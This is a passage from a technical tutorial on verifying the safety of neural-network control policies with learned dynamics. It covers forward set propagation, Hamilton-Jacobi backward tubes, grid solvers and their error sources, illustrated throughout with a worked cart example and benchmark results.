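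Taylor models work badly on wide sets. A Taylor series is accurate near its centre but may diverge further out, however many terms it has. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], Xie and Alanwar report that a degree-10 polynomial with a Taylor remainder gives an enclosure 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, and that raising the degree makes it wider still. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval instead of its centre, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The same problem affects policies that blend two modes of control through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped switch. The sharper the switch, the narrower the set that a Taylor model can handle.

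### Why boxes swell, and what splitting does

Even with perfect bounds on the policy and the model, a sequence of boxes can grow without limit. Suppose each step only rotates the state by 45 degrees. A square of side 1 turns into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has side √2. The next step rotates that whole box, including its four empty corners, so the new box is larger by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn back to the original square, but the computed box has side 16. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

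One remedy is to use shapes that can rotate with the system. A linear Taylor model stores the rotation in its coefficients, so only the remainder needs wrapping. Zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes built by adding line segments, can also be rotated exactly. But each step adds segments or polynomial terms, so tools have to simplify the shape occasionally, which reintroduces some wrapping.

Another way to reduce the approximation error is to split the initial set into pieces, compute a tube for each, and take the union. Linear approximations are more accurate over a shorter range. For a smooth function, halving the width of a piece cuts the error to about a quarter. In the two-neuron example, cutting [−1, 1] at −0.5 and 0.5 gives three pieces inside which neither ReLU has a kink, so the bounds on the policy become exact. The tubes can be computed in parallel, and each piece whose tube misses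 the unsafe set is proved safe even if other tubes reach it.

Everett and colleagues used the time saved by fast linear bounds to split the initial set. Their tubes had one-fifth the excess of those from an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more precise but slower kind of optimisation, and took 1/150 of the computing time. In a test of DiffReach, splitting into eight pieces cut the average volume of the computed sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Halving every side of a box makes four pieces in two dimensions but 4,096 in twelve, so tools usually split only the dimensions that matter most.

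### Collisions between time steps

A tube computed in discrete time contains only the states at the time steps. At 5 m/s with steps of 0.5 s, a robot moves 2.5 m per step. If it starts between 0 and 1 m, the sets at 0, 0.5 and 1 s are [0, 1], [2.5, 3.5] and [5, 6]. A post between 4.0 and 4.6 m touches none of these sets, although every trajectory passes through it.

A bound on the robot's speed closes the gaps between time steps, which shorter steps generally only reduce. If the robot never exceeds speed v and a step lasts h, then at any moment it is within vh/2 of its position at the nearer time step. If the unsafe set is widened by vh/2 on every side, it is then sufficient to check only the time steps. Here vh/2 is 1.25 m, so the post widens to [2.75, 5.85] and overlaps [2.5, 3.5], and the check detects the danger. The speed bound has to come from the machine's known limits, because a model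 trained to predict one step ahead isn't fitted to what happens during the step.

The Taylor model avoids the problem because elapsed time is one of its variables and the remainder holds for the entire step. Published guarantees differ in whether they cover the time between steps. Everett and colleagues compare the tube with obstacles only at the time steps. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates concern a discrete map, and that extending them to the continuous system requires bounding the integration error and enclosing the states within each step.

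### Safe, unsafe or undecided

An over-approximated tube can prove safety but not danger, so the check has three possible verdicts for the augmented model (the learned model together with every error in D).

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The over-approximated tube misses the unsafe set | Safe |
| A counterexample, or an under-approximated tube, reaches the unsafe set | Unsafe |
| The over-approximated tube touches the unsafe set, and neither kind of evidence for "unsafe" exists | Undecided |

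A counterexample is a specific starting state and error sequence that lead into the unsafe set. Xie and Alanwar's program returns only "proven" or "unknown". They stress that "unknown" carries no information, because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures.

Gupta and Hwang's two-valued rule counts any contact as "unsafe", which is correct for an exact tube. They chose a grid method over convex polyhedra because it can represent sets with inward-curving boundaries, and they describe the resulting tube as accurate. The tube is still a numerical approximation, so a narrow overlap or gap may be an artefact of the computation.

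The cart example illustrates all three verdicts. The cart starts in [0, 2], moves at speed 1 + d for 2.8 time units, divided into 28 steps of 0.1, and must stay out of [5, 6], where the track is missing. If the model is exact, each step shifts the interval by 0.1, so the last interval is [2.8, 4.8] and the tube is [0, 4.8]. The verdict is "safe" because the tube ends 0.2 short of the missing track.

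With an error of up to 0.1 either way, each step moves the lower end by 0.09 and the upper end by 0.11. After 28 steps the interval is [2.52, 5.08] and the tube is [0, 5.08]. The tube overlaps the missing track by 0.08, so it no longer proves safety, and the overlap alone leaves the verdict "undecided". In the worst case the error set allows, a cart starts at 2 with d = 0.1 throughout and reaches position 5 after 3/1.1 ≈ 2.73 time units, just before the horizon. This counterexample changes the verdict to "unsafe". That verdict applies only to the augmented model, because nobody has shown that the real cart ever runs 10% fast for that long.

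A false alarm at first looks the same as a real violation. Suppose the error is at most 0.05, so the true tube is [0, 4.94] and the cart is safe, but a loose tool adds 0.003 to the upper end at every step. Over 28 steps this adds 0.084, and the computed tube reaches 5.024. The two-valued rule would classify the policy as unsafe, while the three-valued rule would leave it undecided. Because the policy is safe, no search will find a counterexample, but a tighter computation can still prove it safe.

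In practice, tools look for counterexamples by simulation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in one of them, CORA, which first simulates random runs. If a run enters the unsafe set, CORA repeats it as a set computation, because rounding and integration errors could have produced the violation. It tries to prove safety for the whole initial set only if no run fails.

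### What current tools can decide

The report by Sasaki and colleagues gives the results of the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, for systems with neural-network controllers. Four tools took part, and there were 12 benchmark problems. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved variety of zonotope. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the dynamics. A selection of their results:

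| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result listed | unknown |

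Every "unknown" in the table means the computed tube was too wide to show whether the controller is correct. For the quadrotor, simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove this only for an initial set a hundred times narrower in each uncertain dimension. CROWN-Reach proved correctness for the full initial set by splitting that set into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour.

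Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its unusual safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's tube grows out of control on this problem, and the size of a tube doesn't depend on the condition it is checked against. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of initial speeds was halved, which suggests that the wide initial set contributes to the failure.

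The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action fixed for a short period. Because of this difference, immrax found a trajectory that fails on the single pendulum, where the other three tools verified the controller. A verdict therefore applies only to the update timing that was modeled, so an engineer has to model the update rate that the machine will use.

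The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of verdicts has hardly changed since 2025. The competition provides the dynamics as known equations. If the dynamics were a learned model instead, a tool would have to bound a second network, in addition to the controller, at every step.

DiffReach does this on a graphics processor. Its largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. With the initial positions and velocities uncertain by 0.05, it computed 100 steps of 0.02 s in 0.198 s. A single quadrotor with 12 variables took 0.140 s, so six times as many variables took about 41% longer. In the position dimensions, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Simulated runs never fill the whole reachable set, so the computed sets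 were on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

How tight the sets are depends on the system and the horizon. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand's position was 1.75 times the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. Splitting into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44. For a quadrotor under a neural-network policy in continuous time, making the horizon five times as long raised the median ratio of computed to sampled volume from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding runs in which the computed volume became infinite. Splitting into eight pieces lowered the median to 6.2 and reduced the share of runs with infinite volume from 42% to 24%.

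The guarantee covers only the learned dynamics. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* suggests adding calibrated bounds on the model's error to the reachable sets. In a Taylor model, these bounds go into the remainder at each step. Without them, DiffReach proves only that the policy is safe in the learned model, which in the cart example means using the interval [0, 4.8] instead of [0, 5.08].

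### Training policies that are easier to verify

Some policies produce wide tubes because of the way they were trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour on individual trajectories, and the resulting network may react so sharply to small changes in state that linear bounds fit it badly.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) build verification into training. Their loss function combines the usual reward with a penalty based on how far the computed reachable sets extend into the unsafe set. Training begins with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages. The program stores the parts of the initial set that failed or nearly failed, so that later training doesn't undo earlier gains. If it still can't prove safety from some initial states, it groups them by the kind of violation, tunes a separate copy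 of the policy for each group, and selects the copy for the actual initial state at run time.

This table compares the method with six others for safe reinforcement learning. "Verified steps" is the longest horizon over which the tool proved the policy safe from every state in the initial set.

| Task | Verified steps, Wu and colleagues | Verified steps, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best other method |
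|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoiding moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Reward fell sharply in lane following, moderately on the 3D quadrotor, and little or not at all elsewhere. The comparison is also stricter than it looks, because the count of provably safe steps ends once safety can't be proved for even a small part of the initial set. In lane following, the other methods' policies were provably safe for all 80 steps over 88.5% to 99.8% of the initial set.

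On the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, the methods differ in how much the tool could prove safe. For one of the other methods, sampling found 99.5% of the initial set safe over 50 steps, but the tool could not prove any of it safe. Most of that policy's starting states are probably safe, but their verdict is still "undecided". All of these proofs treat a ReLU network as the true dynamics, without an error set.

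DiffReach has since extended the idea to the learned model. It trains dynamics and policy with the loss

L = L_task + λ log(1 + V),

where L_task is the ordinary prediction or tracking error, V is the sum of the widths of the computed sets along the tube, and λ sets how much weight the widths get. In its tests on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, this gave much tighter tubes with a slight loss of accuracy.

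ARCH-COMP now includes a benchmark for the effect. A robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, under either a policy from standard reinforcement learning or one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 411.6 s to verify the standard policy and 2.3 s to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 134.9 s and 22.5 s. JuliaReach could not verify the standard policy but verified the set-trained one in 7.6 s. For someone who can still retrain, changing the policy may take less work than improving the tube computation, as long as they then measure the error set again under the new policy.

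### Beyond the horizon

A "safe" verdict covers only the time up to the horizon T. The cart with an exact model is safe for 2.8 time units, but a cart that starts at 2 reaches the missing track after 3, and by time 5 the cart has reached it from every start in the initial set. The policy always drives to the right, so the verdict was "safe" only because the horizon ended before the cart reached the missing track. Such a verdict is enough for a machine that performs a short manoeuvre and then stops, but not for one that runs all day.

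An invariant set closes the gap. It is a set that no trajectory leaves once inside. If an invariant set contains the initial set and misses the unsafe set, the system is safe for as long as it runs. Suppose the cart's policy is to command speed 3 − x instead, so that

ẋ = 3 − x + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1.

At position 3.1 the speed is −0.1 + d, which is never positive, so the cart can't move past 3.1. At position 0 the speed is at least 2.9, so it can't move below 0. The interval [0, 3.1] is therefore invariant. Since it contains [0, 2] and doesn't overlap [5, 6], a cart that starts in [0, 2] never reaches [5, 6], however long the horizon.

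Set propagation can find such sets for neural-network policies. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, compute over-approximated sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, and after each step check two conditions:

- The newest set Xₖ lies inside the union of all the earlier ones.
- None of the sets touches the unsafe set.

If none of the sets X₀ to Xₖ touches the unsafe set and Xₖ lies inside the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁, the system is safe forever. Every state in that union has its successors in X₁ to Xₖ, which all lie inside the union, so no trajectory can leave it. If a set touches the unsafe set, the procedure stops without a conclusion, for the same reason that an overlap is inconclusive over a finite horizon. The procedure may also run forever, if no new set ever falls inside the union of the earlier ones.

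The choice of shape decides which of these happens. In one of their examples, a car follows another at 28 m/s, starting 20 to 40 m behind it. Boxes bound each car's position separately and don't capture the distance between them, so the computed sets soon include a collision. Octagons can also bound the difference between two positions, which keeps the computed distance safe, but the sets never settle, because both cars keep moving down the road and each new set lies further along than the last. Bacci and colleagues succeeded with a shape designed for the problem, which bounds the distance between the cars but not their positions on the road. Such a shape has to be chosen by hand for each system, though they found that one choice worked for several policies.

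With a learned model, the error bound has to hold throughout the invariant set for as long as the machine runs. Worn tyres or a heavier load can push the error outside D long after the validation data were recorded, and the proof then no longer applies.

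## Computing the backward tube on a grid

The forward check returned "unsafe" for the cart with an error of up to 0.1, but not every start is dangerous. A cart that starts at 0 gets no further than 3.08 in 2.8 time units, for any error within that bound. The backward tube separates the dangerous starts from the safe ones.

### Why the two tubes agree

Mitchell proves that the forward and backward may-reach tubes lead to the same safety verdict. Suppose some admissible error takes the system from the initial set into the unsafe set within the horizon. The end of that trajectory lies in both the forward tube and the unsafe set, and its start lies in both the backward tube and the initial set, so each pair overlaps. Conversely, either overlap implies that such a trajectory exists. The proof assumes that the dynamics don't change with time, so a trajectory remains possible when it starts at a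 different time.

The agreement depends on treating the error as worst-case. A forward must-reach tube contains the states that the system reaches from somewhere in the initial set under every admissible error. For the cart it is [0, 4.52], which doesn't include the gap in the track even though some carts can reach it. Mitchell found that such a tube doesn't even show whether a well-chosen input would keep the system safe.

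### A value for every state

The grid method gives every state a number and defines the tube as the states whose number is at most zero. It starts from a function l that describes the unsafe set, with l(x) ≤ 0 inside the set and l(x) > 0 outside. The usual choice is the signed distance to the set's boundary. For the missing track between 5 and 6 this is

l(x) = |x − 5.5| − 0.5,

which is 3 at position 2, zero at both ends of the gap and −0.5 in its middle. If there are several obstacles, l is the smallest of their individual functions.

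The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system can encounter between time t and the horizon T if it is at x at time t:

V(x, t) = min over all admissible errors, and over all times τ from t to T, of l(x(τ)).

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes this minimum as the trajectory's closest approach to the failure set. If V(x, 0) ≤ 0, some admissible error brings the system from x into that set, so x belongs to the may-reach tube. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that this formulation replaces a yes-or-no question with a quantity to optimise, so the methods of optimal control can be used.

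For the cart, V can be worked out by hand. The worst error for a start to the left of the gap is +0.1 throughout, which carries the cart 3.08 to the right. Hence, for x up to 5.5,

V(x, 0) = max(5 − x − 3.08, −0.5).

At position 2 the value is −0.08, which matches the 0.08 overlap between the forward tube and the gap. At position 1 it is 0.92, so even the fastest cart from there stops 0.92 short of the gap. The value is zero at 1.92, so the backward tube is [1.92, 6] and the safe subset is [0, 1.92), or 96% of the initial set. An operator who wants a margin of 0.2 can keep only the starts with V ≥ 0.2, which are the positions up to 1.72.

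Most of the literature adds a second decision to this calculation. Bansal and colleagues set up a game in which a controller maximizes the value and a disturbance minimizes it, and they must specify what information each player has about the other's moves. When the policy is fixed, the action is π(x) and the model error is the only input left, so the calculation needs neither the game nor these assumptions.

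Obstacles can therefore be handled one at a time. A start is unsafe if some error leads from it to either obstacle, so the tube of both obstacles together is the union of their separate tubes. Computing them separately also shows which obstacle makes a start unsafe. Handling obstacles separately doesn't work when the controller is free to choose its actions, because it may be able to avoid each obstacle alone but not both.

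### From the value to an equation

For most systems, we can't write down the worst trajectory from every state, so we use a computer to solve a partial differential equation that V satisfies, working backward in time from the horizon. Deriving this equation takes five steps.

1. At time T no time remains, so V(x, T) = l(x).
2. Suppose V is known at time t + h, where h is small. During the step, an error d moves the system from x to x + h(f̂ + d), where f̂ is short for f̂(x, π(x)). The lowest l from now on is either l(x) or the lowest value encountered after the step: V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over d of V(x + h(f̂ + d), t + h) }.
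3. Replace l(x) in this formula with V(x, t + h). The result stays the same. V(x, t + h) can't exceed l(x), because the trajectory begins at x, and it can't be below V(x, t), because extra time can only lower a minimum.
4. Approximate the change in V over the step by its gradient ∇V, the list of its slopes p₁, …, pₙ in the n state dimensions. This gives V(x, t) ≈ V(x, t + h) + h·min{0, H}, where H = min over d in D of ∇V·(f̂ + d).
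5. Subtract V(x, t) from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink to zero.

The result is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The Hamiltonian, H, is the rate at which V changes along the motion under the worst-case error. To the left of the gap, V has slope −1 wherever it isn't yet flat, so H = −1.1. Each extra unit of horizon lowers V there by 1.1 and moves the edge of the tube 1.1 to the left. To the right of 5.5, the slope is +1 and H = 0.9. Taking the minimum of H and zero then leaves V unchanged, which is correct because a cart there is moving away from the middle of the gap, so l is lowest at its starting position.

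Without the minimum, the equation would give only the starting positions from which the cart can be in the gap at exactly time 2.8, namely [1.92, 3.48]. This leaves out 4, even though a cart that starts there crosses the gap and is past it by then under every admissible error.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* that the states with V ≤ 0 are exactly the backward tube. Their proof adds an imaginary input that can slow or freeze the system. A trajectory that enters the unsafe set can then stop there until the horizon, so a test at the final time detects it. Freezing never takes the system to a state it would not otherwise visit, so it adds no false members to the tube.

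The proof covers solutions with kinks, where ∇V doesn't exist. The cart's solution has one at 5.5. The theorem is about the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that is unique under the theorem's assumptions and equals V.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are bounded and Lipschitz continuous. Gupta and Hwang make the same assumption about the learned model and note that networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh satisfy it easily. The policy has to satisfy it too, which rules out policies that jump between two actions at a boundary. If the error bound differs from zone to zone, it should rise continuously from the smaller value to the larger one before the state enters the zone with the larger bound.

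### The sign of the error term

When D is a box, the minimum in H has a simple formula. Let the error in dimension i lie between −Δᵢ and Δᵢ. The error adds p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ to ∇V·f̂, and each term can be minimised separately. If pᵢ is positive, the worst error is −Δᵢ. If pᵢ is negative, it is Δᵢ. Either way the term equals −|pᵢ|Δᵢ, so

H = ∇V·f̂ − Σ|pᵢ|Δᵢ.

The minus sign means that the error always pushes towards lower values of V, and therefore towards the unsafe set.

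Other error sets give similar formulas. If the box is centred on the mean residual instead of zero, the worst error in coordinate i is the lower end of its interval where pᵢ is positive and the upper end where pᵢ is negative. If the bound limits the length of the error vector to ε, as a Lipschitz bound usually does, the sum becomes ε times the length of ∇V. If the bound varies with the state, the formula uses Δᵢ at x.

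The final equation that Gupta and Hwang display has a plus sign instead:

H = ∇V·f̂ + Σ|pᵢ|Δᵢ.

The displayed equation suits a goal, because an adversarial error pushes the state away from the target set and so maximises H. The paper mentions the change for an unsafe set in one sentence after the derivation, but doesn't print the resulting equation. A reader who copies the displayed equation and replaces the goal with an obstacle will compute the must-reach tube.

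Whether a free control maximises or minimises the Hamiltonian also depends on the type of set. In *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024), the control maximises it when the set is a failure set and minimises it when the set is a target.

On the cart, the wrong sign certifies every start:

| Error term | H to the left of the gap | Backward tube | Starts certified as safe |
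|---|---|---|---|
| Minus, correct for an unsafe set | −1.1 | [1.92, 6] | [0, 1.92) |
| None, exact model | −1.0 | [2.20, 6] | [0, 2] |
| Plus, correct for a goal | −0.9 | [2.48, 6] | [0, 2] |

With the plus sign, the edge of the tube moves left at the speed of the slowest cart. The resulting tube, [2.48, 6], doesn't touch the initial set, so a start at 1.95 passes the check even though a cart starting there at speed 1.1 reaches the gap after 2.77 time units. The mistake also gets worse as the model becomes less accurate, because the tube shrinks and the policy would look safer. If the error bound doubles to 0.2, the correct edge moves from 1.92 to 1.64, while the wrong one moves from 2.48 to 2.76.

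This suggests testing the software by enlarging D and computing the tube again. The tube for an unsafe set must not shrink. A second test is to check that the backward tube contains the starting state of the forward check's counterexample, here position 2. If the forward check has found a real counterexample but the backward tube contains no initial state, one of the two computations is wrong.

Checking the code for a minus sign is not a reliable test, because the correct sign depends on how the software treats time. *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods* (Mitchell, 2007) describes widely used software that runs time forwards from the unsafe set and therefore needs −H in place of H, which makes the correct error term +Σ|pᵢ|Δᵢ. The program also has to minimise over the error before it changes the sign. Reversing the dynamics first and then minimising gives the must-reach tube again.

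### When the minimum has no formula

In a robot with a camera, the policy acts on an estimate of the state, so an estimation error changes the action in a way that depends on the whole network, rather than simply adding a term to the dynamics. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, include these errors in the minimum that defines H. For a simple controller, they solve the minimisation exactly. For a neural network, they use a method derived from CROWN to bound the actions it could choose at each grid point under any admissible estimation error, then minimise over that range.

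The second approach gives a lower bound on H. This errs on the safe side, because a lower H makes V fall faster and the tube larger. Mitchell warns that if a program tests only a finite sample of inputs and misses the worst one, it overestimates H and makes the tube too small.

Even an exact minimum can be pessimistic, because it lets the error change at every instant. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this may be excessive for a parameter that is unknown but constant, such as the weight of a load. This makes no difference for the cart, because the worst error is constant.

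### Solving the equation

A computer stores V at the points of a grid over the state space and computes it backwards in time from the horizon. The calculation below uses grid spacing wᵢ in dimension i and a time step h.

1. Compute l at every grid point. These are the values at time T.
2. Evaluate the policy and the learned model at every grid point and store f̂(x, π(x)). Neither changes with time, so one evaluation per point is enough.
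3. Estimate the slopes of V. In each dimension there are two candidates: the difference from the previous point divided by the spacing, pᵢ⁻, and the difference from the next point divided by the spacing, pᵢ⁺.
4. Combine the two slopes into an approximate Hamiltonian Ĥ.
5. Replace V with V + h·min{0, Ĥ} and return to step 3, until the time reaches zero.

The grid method works with almost any network architecture because step 2 only evaluates the networks at individual points, whereas set propagation has to bound their output over whole regions. Gupta and Hwang used an existing MATLAB package, helperOC, and replaced its dynamics with the learned model and its optimised action with π(x).

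The choice of slope in step 4 determines whether the computation is stable. The value at a point depends on where the system goes next, so the slope should be taken on the side the system is moving toward. For the cart, which always moves right, this is pᵢ⁺. An upwind scheme makes this choice at every point. If the slope were taken on the other side, V would depend on positions the cart has already left, and small errors would grow from step to step.

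With a modelling error there may be no single upwind side. Where the learned model predicts a speed of 0.02 and the error may be 0.05 either way, the system could move in either direction. The Lax–Friedrichs method avoids having to choose. It averages the two slopes and adds a smoothing term:

Ĥ = H(average slopes) + Σ αᵢ(pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻)/2.

The coefficient αᵢ must be at least the greatest possible speed in dimension i, here |f̂ᵢ| + Δᵢ, because a smaller value can make the computation unstable. A value larger than necessary only adds smoothing. Where V is smooth, the two slopes are nearly equal and the extra term almost vanishes. At a kink, the term rounds the corner and prevents oscillations.

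The time step also has an upper limit. Each update uses only nearby points, so the system must not cross more than about one grid cell per step. In several dimensions, the condition is h·Σ(αᵢ/wᵢ) ≤ 1. For the cart, with a spacing of 0.1 and a top speed of 1.1, h can be at most 0.091.

The simple update in step 5 has an error proportional to h. Runge–Kutta methods reduce this error by combining several updates. The second-order version in Mitchell's toolbox performs two updates and averages the result with the values it started from. Fitting curves through several neighbouring points and favouring the fit that oscillates least gives more accurate slopes. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) implements the same combination of upwind slopes, Lax–Friedrichs smoothing and Runge–Kutta steps for graphics processors.

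The grid only needs to cover the forward tube with some margin, because trajectories from the initial set stay inside the tube and the values at the initial states depend only on states within it. If the earlier check showed that the error bound holds throughout the forward tube, computing the values at the initial states requires no further data. The size of the covered region still affects the amount of computation, because the number of grid points multiplies with each additional state variable.

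Let l₀ be a function that is at most zero inside the initial set. Once V is known, we can find the safe subset by selecting the grid points where l₀(x) ≤ 0 and V(x, 0) > 0.

The same program can compute a forward tube if the initial set replaces the unsafe set and the dynamics run in reverse. For the cart, this gives all positions from which a cart moving left at a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 can reach [0, 2] within 2.8 time units. These positions are [0, 5.08], as before. Gupta and Hwang computed both of their tubes with this method.

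### What "exact" covers

The level set method, the grid method described here, computes an approximation of the reachable tube. Gupta and Hwang write that it computes "an exact reachable tube", but the theorem behind this claim only shows that the equation's true solution describes the tube exactly, and a computer approximates that solution. Mitchell and colleagues say they aim for the most accurate result in their own numerical schemes and don't guarantee an over-approximation, so "the error may be of either sign".

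In the cart example, the computed tube is too small, which is the dangerous kind of error. With a grid spacing of 0.1, 56 simple updates with a time step of 0.05, and Lax–Friedrichs smoothing, the tube begins at about 1.938 instead of 1.92. The smoothing rounds off the bottom of V, which raises the values nearby, and the effect spreads to the edge of the tube. The program therefore certifies a start at 1.93 as safe, although a cart at speed 1.1 reaches the gap from there after 2.79 time units. Halving the spacing and the time step moves the computed edge to about 1.923.

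Mitchell and colleagues tested a more accurate scheme on a collision problem with three state variables, in which one vehicle pursues another and the boundary of the tube can be calculated analytically. They compared the computed tube with about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3% of a cell. The largest error matters more for a safety check, because wrongly certifying even one starting state as safe can lead to a crash.

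A practical precaution is to remove every start with V ≤ ε, for some small positive ε, instead of V ≤ 0. On the coarse cart grid, ε = 0.1 moves the edge to about 1.83. This removes the good starts between 1.83 and 1.92 but no longer certifies any bad ones. Comparing the tubes from two grid spacings helps in choosing ε, but it only estimates the remaining error, so the result is still not a proof.

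Mitchell and colleagues mention schemes from viability theory, a related approach to reachability, that are guaranteed to give an over-approximation or an under-approximation. These schemes locate the boundary only to within a grid cell, whereas a continuous V can place it between grid points.

So the grid method avoids most of the false alarms of set propagation, but a narrow strip of bad starts may pass as safe.

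### Systems that pull trajectories together

When computing the backward tube, a small grid error becomes a large one in contracting systems, where trajectories from different starts move closer together over time. Many good controllers are designed to create this behaviour so that the machine reaches the same path or resting point wherever it starts.

Suppose the cart follows the policy that commands speed 3 − x, the model is exact, and the unsafe set now begins at 2.9. The distance between any two carts shrinks by a factor of e^2.8 ≈ 16.4 over the horizon, and a cart reaches the unsafe set in time if it starts at 1.36 or beyond. Because all carts end up near 3, their closest approach to the unsafe set hardly depends on where they started, so V is nearly flat around the edge of the tube, with a slope of −0.061. If the grid computation makes V too high by 0.01, the edge moves from 1.36 to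 1.52, an error 16.4 times as large as the error in V.

Mitchell derived this effect for general dynamics. A small displacement of the state grows or shrinks at rates given by the eigenvalues of F, the matrix of derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state. Strongly negative eigenvalues make errors shrink quickly in a forward computation. Running time backward reverses the signs of the eigenvalues, so those errors grow just as quickly.

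One of Mitchell's examples is a toggle circuit, an electronic component whose output switches at half the rate of its input. Other researchers had verified it with forward reachability. The circuit's dynamics contract so strongly that the error of a backward computation could grow by a factor of e^1000 or more over the short interval Mitchell simulated, which is too much for any refinement of the grid to offset.

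Impacts can have the same effect. In another of Mitchell's examples, a block rocks from one edge to the other and loses some of its motion at each impact. Backward errors grow by a quarter at each impact if the block keeps 80% of its motion, and a thousandfold if the block is soft and keeps only 0.1%.

A forward method applied to time-reversed dynamics also computes the backward tube, but Mitchell shows that it has the same sensitivity, because the sensitivity comes from the tube itself rather than from the algorithm.

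Forward simulation remains accurate in contracting systems, so it can check the edge of a computed tube. The engineer simulates runs that start just outside the tube, choosing the error at every moment from the signs of the slopes pᵢ. If a run enters the unsafe set, the tube was too small there. Even if no run does, the edge may still be wrong, because inaccuracies in V can give its slopes the wrong signs.

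## Finding safe starting states without a grid

At 100 points per dimension, the grid method needs 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six. Methods that compute with boxes and other simple shapes avoid this growth. They can also guarantee that any error is on the cautious side, so that no unsafe starting state is labeled safe.

### Why running a policy backward fails

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives two reasons why we can't find the dangerous starting states by running the unsafe set backward through a neural network policy. The ReLU returns 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 leaves infinitely many possible inputs. A layer's weight matrix may also have no inverse. For example, a layer that uses position and speed only through their sum gives the same output for position 1 and speed 2 as for position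 2 and speed 1.

The two-neuron policy from the forward computation, a = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x + 0.5), has the same property. Its action is −1 at every state of 0.5 or more and 0 at every state of −0.5 or less. From an action of −1, we can therefore infer only that the state was at least 0.5.

Like the grid method, the methods below therefore use the policy only in the forward direction. They search for states whose successors are unsafe, which doesn't require an inverse.

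### Checking the initial set cell by cell

The simplest method needs only a tool that computes forward tubes. It splits the initial set into cells, as a forward check may do to tighten its tubes, and keeps the cells whose tubes miss the unsafe set. These cells are guaranteed to lie inside the safe subset.

For the cart with an error of up to 0.1, the tube from a cell ends 3.08 beyond the cell's upper edge. With four equal cells, the first three pass and [1.5, 2] fails, which certifies 75% of the initial set, while the true safe subset is 96%. Halving only the cells that fail is more efficient. Four rounds certify [0, 1.875], or 94%, with nine forward checks, while equal cells of the same final width would take 16.

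Cells on the edge of the safe subset always fail because they contain both safe and unsafe starting states. Halving the cell width roughly doubles the number of edge cells in two dimensions but multiplies it by about 32 in six dimensions. Other failed cells may be entirely safe but have loose tubes, so a failed cell remains undecided unless a simulated run from it reaches the unsafe set.

Cell-by-cell checking works well for contracting systems, whose forward tubes narrow over time, but badly where a policy sends neighbouring trajectories in different directions. Rober and colleagues trained a policy to steer a ground robot around a square obstacle, passing above it from some starts and below it from others. When the initial set straddled the dividing line, both routes were safe, but a single box around both also covered the obstacle. They point out that splitting the initial set would help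 only if the split exactly followed the dividing line. Because a ReLU network is continuous, very small cells on the line could still pass the check over a finite horizon, but finding them may take many rounds of splitting.

### Bounding predecessors with linear programs

Working backward from the obstacle avoids the split, because a good policy leads few or no states into the obstacle. Rober and colleagues do this with linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Their method, BReach-LP, assumes known linear dynamics, where taking action a in state x gives the next state Ax + Ba + c, and it computes each step back in three operations.

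1. Ignore the policy. Using only the limits on the action, find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which some permitted action leads into the unsafe set. This takes two linear programs per variable and gives a box, the search region.
2. Use CROWN to find two linear functions that bound the policy from below and above over the search region.
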